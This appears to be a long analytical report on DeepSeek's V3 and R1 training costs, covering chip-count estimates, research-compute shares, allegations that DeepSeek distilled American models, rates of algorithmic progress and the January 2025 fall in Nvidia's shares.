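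None of these totals is confirmed. Patel and colleagues state their count as a belief and refer readers to their firm's model of chip supply for details. DeepSeek's papers describe far smaller clusters, of at most 2,048 H800s. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the US restricted them, while US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s it was not allowed to have. If DeepSeek did not have the 10,000 H100s, SemiAnalysis's total would be several hundred million dollars too high.

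One of SemiAnalysis's arguments now looks weak. Patel and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the January paper because the figure would have shown that it had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for less than 12 days. This figure is self-reported, so it does not settle whether DeepSeek had undisclosed chips, but R1's training as described did not require a large number of them.

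The $1.6 billion would be a poor measure of V3's cost even if it were exactly right. DeepSeek shared its chips with its owner, High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, serving users, research and training. Ten thousand H800s provide about 88 million chip hours in a year, and V3 used 2.8 million of them, or 3 percent. For a company starting with no chips, a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $61 million to buy, at the $30,000 that Interconnects uses for an H100, and the company could keep using it after the run.

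An Interconnects essay tried to estimate DeepSeek's spending beyond the final training run. Developers usually test ideas on many small models before a large run. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, fine-tuned about a thousand models to settle on a method for the last stage of training Tülu 3. Based on this practice, the essay suggests that V3's preparatory experiments took two to four times the compute of the final run, which would be $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's rental price. It puts the cost of running the whole company for a year nearer $500 million, including at least $100 million or so for compute and more than $10 million for a technical team of 139 listed authors. This annual estimate is rough, and the essay acknowledges that its author did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips or what it costs to run such a business in China.

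### How much research compute goes into final runs

Heim and Huang suggest that a developer may need many chips to learn how to train with few. Company accounts provide a partial test of this idea.

In 2026, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, compared these amounts with the cost of the models each company had released, and set the results beside an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

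| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies' spending comes from their share prospectuses. Denain and Wu matched it to models released one quarter later, since a company pays for the research some months before a release. They then estimated the cost of each final run from its training compute:

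cost = FLOP / (peak operations per second × share of peak speed × 3,600) × price per chip hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They knew neither the share of peak speed nor the hourly price, so they drew 50,000 random combinations, with most values between 15 and 35 percent of peak speed for ordinary training and between $1.50 and $3.00 per hour. For V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using their peak speed for 8-bit training, the formula gives between $2.6 million and $12 million across these ranges. DeepSeek's own figure falls well within that span, but an outsider who knew only the compute could not have narrowed the cost down much further.

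MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6 to 24 percent. That is a lower bound, because they could not remove the research spending on Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers the computing services it bought from other companies but not the equipment it owned, so its true share could be lower. The shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

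Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and DeepSeek is not one of them. But if V3's final run had taken a share between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the research compute behind it would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. Interconnects' guess about experiments implies a share of 20 to 33 percent, which gives a somewhat lower total of $17 million to $28 million. Either total would be several times the published figure but a small part of SemiAnalysis's estimate for the servers.

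Denain and Wu also considered whether a company behind the frontier can skip much of the research. Such a company can read the leaders' papers, study their models' behavior or train on their outputs, so it should be able to put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

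### The distillation allegations

If DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones, its low costs may partly reflect research that other companies paid for. OpenAI began to raise this concern privately shortly after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Patel and colleagues also said in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. This is difficult to prove from the models alone because, as Interconnects points out, so many of ChatGPT's answers were already on the web that a developer could collect them unintentionally.

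When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, Gibney reports, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 led him to think DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. The denial is fairly narrow, since it covers reasoning examples for R1 and does not rule out other uses of American models.

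The accusations became more detailed in 2026. In a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and of using new methods to hide it. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used fraudulent accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through the data attached to their requests. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. Others had it grade answers against a list of criteria, so it could serve as the scoring model in reinforcement learning.

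In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios made a similar charge against foreign developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that distillation let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies in a joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through "extensive malicious distillation".

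The advisory is weaker evidence about the original V3 and R1 than it appears. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign had run since late 2024 and contributed to the training of both models. But of the American models they list as targets (Claude 3.7 and later versions, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, GPT-5 and several variants of GPT-4), only GPT-4 variants were available before R1 came out in January 2025. The others could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1, or to their successors. A campaign that started in late 2024 would also have been too late for most of V3's pre-training data, which ran only to July 2024. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offered no cost accounting of their own and relied on DeepSeek's technical report, which had openly stated that the figure excluded research on data.

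China rejected the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called the charges groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At the end of September, OpenAI publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that both companies had distilled GPT-6 Astra. The allegations rested largely on anonymous sources, without public technical evidence.

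The evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models at some point is fairly strong, although most of it comes from competitors and from a government that wants to restrict Chinese AI. There is much weaker evidence that distillation explains the quality or the cost of the V3 and R1 of early 2025. Nobody has published an estimate of how much worse those models would have been without distillation.

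Distillation would add little to DeepSeek's bill because another model's answers are cheap. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were as long on average as the 800,000 examples it used to train R1, about 5,400 tokens each, they would total roughly 800 million tokens. At $60 per million, OpenAI's price for o1's output and a high one for the time, those tokens would cost about $48,000, less than 1 percent of $5.6 million.

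DeepSeek would have saved mainly on research. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent large sums to develop models that could write those answers, and DeepSeek would have received some of the benefit without repeating the work. In that sense, the two companies bore part of the cost, but they would have spent the money anyway, and there is no sensible way to assign a share of it to V3. Developers also learn a great deal from each other legitimately. Patel and colleagues, for example, expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

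If distillation did matter a lot, V3's low cost is evidence of what it takes to follow the frontier closely, but much weaker evidence of what it takes to get there first. The first assumption behind compute policy would then remain largely intact, because DeepSeek would have depended on models that other companies had trained with far more compute. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, since extracting and using outputs on this scale also requires advanced chips. This argument is less persuasive for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were a small fraction of the other two companies' totals.

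### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison counts the same things on both sides:

| What is counted | DeepSeek | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hours for one final run | V3: 2.8 million | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: 30.8 million |
| Compute cost of one final run | V3: $5.6 million | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet: tens of millions of dollars |
| Research compute in a year | not published | OpenAI: about $5 billion in 2024 |
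| All spending on AI in a year | about $500 million (Interconnects' estimate) | nearly $10 billion or more at some large companies |

The figure for Claude comes from Patel and colleagues, and those for Llama and the large companies come from Interconnects. DeepSeek used about an eleventh of the chip hours that Meta did, and the dollar gap with Claude may be similar or smaller. The large American companies spent about 20 times as much per year as DeepSeek, if the estimate for DeepSeek is roughly right. The popular contrast of "$6 million against billions" compares DeepSeek's final run with an American company's yearly budget, which gives a ratio of about 900 for OpenAI's research compute.

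Informed writers make the same mistake. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes R1's reported training cost of roughly $6 million as a fraction of "the investments made by leading U.S. laboratories". Those investments include data centers, staff and experiments. DeepSeek also paid for these but left them out of its figure.

The $294,000 figure for turning V3-Base into R1 is even easier to misuse. It should be compared with what OpenAI spent turning an existing model into o1, which OpenAI has not published.

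Prices are another poor guide to training costs. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, a 27-fold difference. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers. They added that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price.

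Even the fair comparisons are between V3 and older models. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3 and GPT-4o seven months before, at a time when the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling severalfold each year. Any competent developer that started later would therefore have had some of V3's cost advantage.

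## Whether V3 beat the usual rate of algorithmic progress

V3 took less compute to train than older models of similar quality, but new models usually do. Whether it beat the usual rate of algorithmic progress depends on what that rate was and which older model V3 is compared with. V3 was roughly on trend relative to GPT-4 and far ahead of the trend relative to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

### How researchers measure the rate

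The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard scaling law for a language model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. More of either lowers the error toward E, the part that no model can remove. The formula contains no date, so it gives a 2015 model and a 2023 model the same error if they have the same N and D. In practice, the newer model does better. Ho and colleagues therefore treated a newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it has. They replaced N with N × eᵃᵗ and D with D × eᵇᵗ, where t is the number of years from a reference year to the model's publication.

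Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of eᵃ⁺ᵇ each year. The group fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on the same collections of text. They tried about 90 versions and kept one that predicted models left out of the fit well. The sum of a and b was about 0.99, so the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.7 years). That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, which people usually round to threefold. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year.

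This estimate covers only pre-training, not later stages such as the reinforcement learning that produced R1. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute improved language models more over those years than better methods did.

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a developer with unusually good methods may therefore choose to train with more or less compute. The fit then confuses the effect of the methods with that of the compute. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts the criticism in Epoch AI's February 2026 overview, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He writes that the bias could run in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

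### What later studies changed

Several later studies also compare existing models, but use other measures of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 standard tests into one capability scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), looked up the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability and measured how fast that minimum fell. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, split the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model.

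Two other groups ran experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to larger models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years.

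| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | prediction error, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined capability scale | about 6-fold |
| MIRI | least compute per capability level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted mean) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, late 2022 to early 2025 | about 3.5-fold |
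| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | experiments on small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is converted from the 7.5-fold gain they found between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart.

Scher's rates are so high partly because they include gains from training after pre-training, and partly because they measure how fast followers catch up, and followers can learn from the leaders. V3 was a follower too, so the catch-up rate is arguably the right one for judging it, but that rate is very uncertain. Scher estimates a separate rate for each capability level, some from only two or three models, and these rates range from twofold to about 30,000-fold per year. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Later models may also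 look better than they are because their developers optimized them for the tests.

The experiments gave lower rates, and Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation. They tested the main improvements to the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, one at a time on a small model. Most saved less than half the compute. All the changes since the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

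Much of the difference appears only at large scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, switching to the transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold. A second improvement that grows with scale came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. It gives another 3.7-fold reduction at that scale, and all other improvements give 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two improvements account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. As companies increased their compute, they gained more from these two improvements, and studies like Ho and colleagues' recorded the growing gains as steady progress in methods.

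The weakness of this result is its extrapolation, which Epoch AI notes spans about five orders of magnitude. If the result is right, however, the threefold trend is a poor standard for judging V3. DeepSeek's rivals in 2024 also built transformers and knew the corrected rule, so neither idea could give V3 an advantage over their models. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters for mixture-of-experts models such as V3. These models appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs as their developers scale them up, but their advantage over dense transformers stays constant at about twofold, with no yearly progress.

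Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, newer datasets cut the compute needed for training 12-fold and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. But their largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. Epoch AI reaches a similar view of the role of data by comparing V3 with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between them, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

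Distillation is another way to train a capable model with less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess from all this evidence was tenfold progress a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The older estimate is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, uses the 8.4-month halving time as an input.

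### Amodei's calculation

In January 2025, Dario Amodei used a trend of this kind to argue that V3's cost was nothing out of the ordinary. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, reasoned as follows:

1. The cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year.
2. The comparable American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were up to a year older than V3, so a model as good as they were should by then have cost three to four times less.
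3. V3 was somewhat worse than these models. Amodei put the difference at a factor of two in training cost and thought this generous to V3.
4. Multiplying four by two, a model like V3 could be eight times cheaper than the American ones and still be on trend.

He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". But he thought highly of DeepSeek's engineering and considered it significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

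Amodei's fourfold rate is a guess. He started from a 2020 paper by his former team at OpenAI, which estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68-fold a year, and raised the figure because progress had probably sped up and because the estimate excluded hardware. His rate therefore counts dollars, while Ho and colleagues' threefold rate counts operations. The two agree fairly well, since the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, and 3 × 1.3 is close to 4.

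*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, objects that fourfold progress a year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000-fold, which its author doesn't believe. The essay suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the chips then spend more time waiting for data, and its engineers win back the lost speed. Counting this as progress in methods, on top of the growth in compute, counts the same gain twice. The essay's author says they have no experience training language models, and Amodei has a lot, but the arithmetic does suggest that progress can't have been fourfold a year for very long.

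Amodei's time gap is also somewhat generous, since the eightfold figure requires a full year. He says Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and he describes the American models as 7 to 10 months older. At fourfold a year, that gap gives a saving of 2.2- to 3.2-fold, or 4.5- to 6.3-fold with the allowance for quality.

Outsiders can't tell whether V3 beat Amodei's trend, because the most important number, the exact cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is missing. Amodei says only that it was "a few $10M's." If that means $20 million to $50 million, Claude cost between 3.6 and 9 times V3's $5.6 million. With the shorter time gap, V3 would be on the trend if Claude had cost $25 million to $35 million, ahead of it at $50 million, and behind it at $20 million.

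Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls he had publicly supported, so he had two reasons to favor a finding that V3 was ordinary. His method is still reasonable, and anyone can repeat it with other models whose compute is better known.

### Three older models as baselines

V3 looks most impressive beside Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, in July 2024. Meta used about 11 times as much compute to train Llama, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, the expected saving over five months is only 3^(5/12), or about 1.6-fold, and an elevenfold saving would take more than two years. Even if it falls by a factor of ten each year, the expected five-month saving is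 only 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI made this comparison in early 2025 and still wrote that V3's improvement "should not be viewed as highly unusual", because compute requirements had long been falling about threefold a year. Some improvement was to be expected, but this one was unusually large, since the trend accounts for only a small part of the gap between these two models.

Some of the gap reflects the inefficiency of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. A mixture of experts saves perhaps two- or threefold in compute. A commenter on Scher's study said Llama's developers were among those who had "poured in" compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher's results are consistent with this. Llama 3.1 405B was the first model in the data at its capability level, and the minimum compute needed to reach that level then fell 210-fold a year, compared with 6- to 26-fold at most other levels. But this is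 weak evidence, because the 210-fold rate depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a very small later model. The commenter also blamed Llama and xAI's Grok 3 for Scher's high overall results, but withdrew this claim when Scher removed both models and the median stayed the same.

V3 was also ahead of the trend compared with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, but by much less than compared with Llama. Qwen2.5 72B, which is also dense, came out in September 2024 and took only about twice as much compute as V3. The threefold trend predicts a 1.3-fold saving over the three months between the two releases, and V3 was better than Qwen2.5 on most tests.

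Comparing V3 with GPT-4 gives a very different result. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and its estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is six times V3's compute. Over that time, the threefold annual trend predicts a 6.8-fold saving and the exact 8.4-month halving time predicts a 5.7-fold saving, so V3 matches the trend almost exactly.

This comparison is unfair to V3, however, because V3 is a better model than the original GPT-4. The scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built allows a rough correction. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-4o scores 1.77. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year, so the difference is worth a little under four months of progress at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest models' training compute at about fivefold a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, these models advanced as if their compute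 were growing 15-fold a year, or about 2.3-fold in just under four months. If V3 was as good as GPT-4o, as DeepSeek's tests suggest, matching it with the methods of early 2023 would have taken about 6 × 2.3 = 14 times V3's compute. Over 21 months, that is a rate of 4.5-fold a year.

The correction depends heavily on V3's quality. If V3 was as good as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.97, the rate rises to nearly eightfold a year. Both results are above the historical trend and within the range of the newer estimates.

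V3 can be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in dollars, because Anthropic has not published Sonnet's training compute. Even that comparison is loose, because Amodei does not say what his cost figure for Sonnet includes. The two models are also hard to rank on quality, since each did better on some tests.

The table shows how large a saving each yearly rate predicts, without any correction for quality:

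| Older model | Time before V3 | Actual ratio to V3 | Predicted at 3-fold | Predicted at 4-fold | Predicted at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | 11 (compute) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 21 months | 6 (compute) | 6.8 | 11 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–10 months | about 4–9 (cost) | 1.9–2.5 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.8–6.8 |

No single rate of algorithmic progress fits all three models. If progress is tenfold a year, V3 was far ahead of the trend that starts from Llama and far behind the one that starts from GPT-4, even after the correction for quality.

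The baselines disagree because the trend is an average, and individual models are scattered widely around it. Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. An elevenfold difference between two models from different companies is well within that range. Over five months, the trend is tiny compared with the scatter, so the comparison with Llama reflects differences between those two models more than the speed of progress. Over 21 months the trend matters more, but V3's close fit to the trend from GPT-4 could still be partly luck.

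Mertens and colleagues also estimated how efficient each developer's models were as a group. DeepSeek's models got 2.3 times as much out of their compute as small developers' models did, while Microsoft's got about 60 times as much. These estimates do not suggest that DeepSeek had a secret method that put it far ahead of everyone else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought it was behind, according to a quotation in Heim and Huang's commentary. He estimated that it needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that its less efficient use of data doubled that amount. Heim and Huang present this as a shortage of compute, but the quotation is about efficiency.

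V3 was probably one of the most efficient large models of its time and clearly beat the best-known open model, but it stayed within the trend among the leading American models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute still explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models in their data, which ran to March 2025. Efficient methods helped most with smaller models that reached a level others had already passed. This supports the assumption that frontier capability needs frontier-scale compute, at least up to March 2025.

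### The compute needed to find better methods

Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek needed many chips to learn how to train with few. The company had operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, and it could rent more from Chinese and foreign cloud companies without breaking the export rules. They think this earlier access to compute was "likely crucial" for developing its methods by trial and error. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, making the more general argument that the "innovation/experimentation engine" behind new methods also runs on compute.

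Neither Heim and Huang nor Karpathy gave figures for the experiments, but Barnett (2025) collected some in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, V3 and the earlier models these were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of every training run in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the researchers' hardware was.

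Many important ideas had taken very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on a single eight-chip machine and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 80,000 times less than V3's final run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Such innovations could still need a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

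Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have made under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already had enough chips for this kind of research.

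Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, however, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of V3's final training run, and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. That is about half of the H800 cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, since an H800 calculates about as fast as an H100.

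Barnett's totals are too low, as the paper acknowledges, because they leave out failed experiments, unpublished early work, training after pre-training, and whatever companies such as OpenAI keep secret. They also leave out most later tests of whether an idea still works in large models. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the totals don't show the minimum compute each discovery required.

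The later tests can take far more compute than the discovery. DeepSeek's trials of its load-balancing method and of two-token prediction took roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP each, or 3,500 times the compute used for the whole transformer paper. Developers run such tests because small experiments can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues add that a method with large benefits at scale may show only modest ones in a small test and get dropped.

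Even so, DeepSeek did not need an enormous number of chips for tests of this size. At the speed of V3's final run, the cluster of 2,048 H800s could have run the trials of one method in under two and a half days. If the final run used about a tenth of all the compute behind V3, just as final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending, the total would be 28 million chip hours, or about 3,200 chips running for a year.

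Heim and Huang are therefore probably right that DeepSeek needed much more compute than the final run used. But these figures don't show that it needed the 50,000 chips they mention. A few thousand could have been enough, far more than a university department has but far fewer than the largest American companies had.

Compute also affects how much a developer gains from a method after someone has found it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classifies the most effective of V3's innovations as compute-dependent, meaning that they work best at large scale. If so, companies with more chips than DeepSeek should gain at least as much from adopting them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as evidence that models could keep improving if the supply of compute stopped growing, and that even the most effective hardware controls could not stop progress completely. This is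 compatible with the innovations being compute-dependent, because V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was a large amount of compute, though not by the standard of frontier models.

Developers also don't have to discover most methods themselves. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, and even that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. Researchers elsewhere had published the other 12. A chip shortage may make it harder for a company to discover new methods, but it is much less of an obstacle to using published ones.

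## The stock market fall and the demand for chips

If DeepSeek could build a model as good as R1 with about two thousand older chips, other companies might need fewer new ones. As this worry spread on Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Insurance Journal (2026). No US company had ever lost so much in a day. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a $279 billion loss in September 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

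### Which shares fell

The figures below for Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank. The falls for Marvell and Broadcom come from a Reuters report carried by the Kashmir Monitor, and Oracle's comes from NBC DFW. The figures for the two power companies come from *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) and are from that afternoon, before the market closed.

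| Company | Role in AI | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | electric power | more than −25% |
| Constellation Energy | electric power | −20% |
| Marvell | data center chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | AI chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | data centers | −14% |
| Alphabet | AI models, cloud computing | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | cloud computing | +0.2% |
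| Meta | AI models | +1.9% |

Companies that sell chips, data center space and electricity lost the most. The biggest buyers of chips lost much less, and Meta's shares rose. One would expect this if investors thought AI would need less computing power than planned, which would hurt sellers of compute and save buyers money.

Analysts at the investment bank Cantor wrote in a note, quoted by NBC DFW, that DeepSeek's release had caused "fears of peak spending on GPUs", the type of chip Nvidia sells. Nvidia's share price had risen about ninefold over the previous two years, so the price depended heavily on the belief that spending would keep growing. Vistra had been the second-best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024 for much the same reason.

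The Cantor analysts thought the fears were wrong and advised clients to buy Nvidia. The shares recovered part of the loss the next day, and a year later they were 58 percent above their level after the fall.

### Why the fall came a month after V3

DeepSeek had already published the $5.6 million figure in V3's technical report on December 26, as The New York Sun's *China’s Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* pointed out at the time. The January paper on R1 gave no training cost. R1 came out on January 20, a US market holiday, and investors had four full trading days to react before stocks fell the following Monday.

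R1 probably made V3's cost seem more important. When V3 came out, it looked like one more good open model, comparable to those from Meta and the French company Mistral, according to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*. R1 then matched OpenAI's o1, the newest kind of model from the leading American company, on many reasoning tests. People could now associate V3's cost of $6 million with a model close to the frontier. That cost looked even smaller because, in the same week, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers.

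DeepSeek's app, which more than a million people downloaded over the weekend before the fall, also brought the news to people who do not read technical reports. The evidence that public attention moved the market is weak. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network, treats January 27 as the peak of public attention, but its choice of date was based partly on the market's reaction, so it cannot show whether the attention or the fall came first.

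Understanding AI doubts that DeepSeek caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, and a week was a long time for Wall Street to take to react. The article suggests that traders had instead learned of President Trump's plan to put tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Trump announced the plan later that day, and the shares did not fall again, though they might have if the news had surprised investors. The article acknowledges that it cannot prove this explanation.

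Tariffs do not easily explain the fall in power company shares. A tariff on Taiwanese chips would make data centers more expensive and might reduce demand for electricity a little, but it is hard to see why it would hurt Vistra more than Nvidia. A fear that AI would need much less computing explains both falls. DeepSeek was probably the main cause, though tariffs may have added to the losses.

### What a one-day fall can show

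A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn. A 17 percent fall could mean they had become sure Nvidia would earn 17 percent less than they had thought. It could also mean they saw a one-in-three chance that it would earn half as much. In that case, most of them would still have thought DeepSeek's models probably changed nothing.

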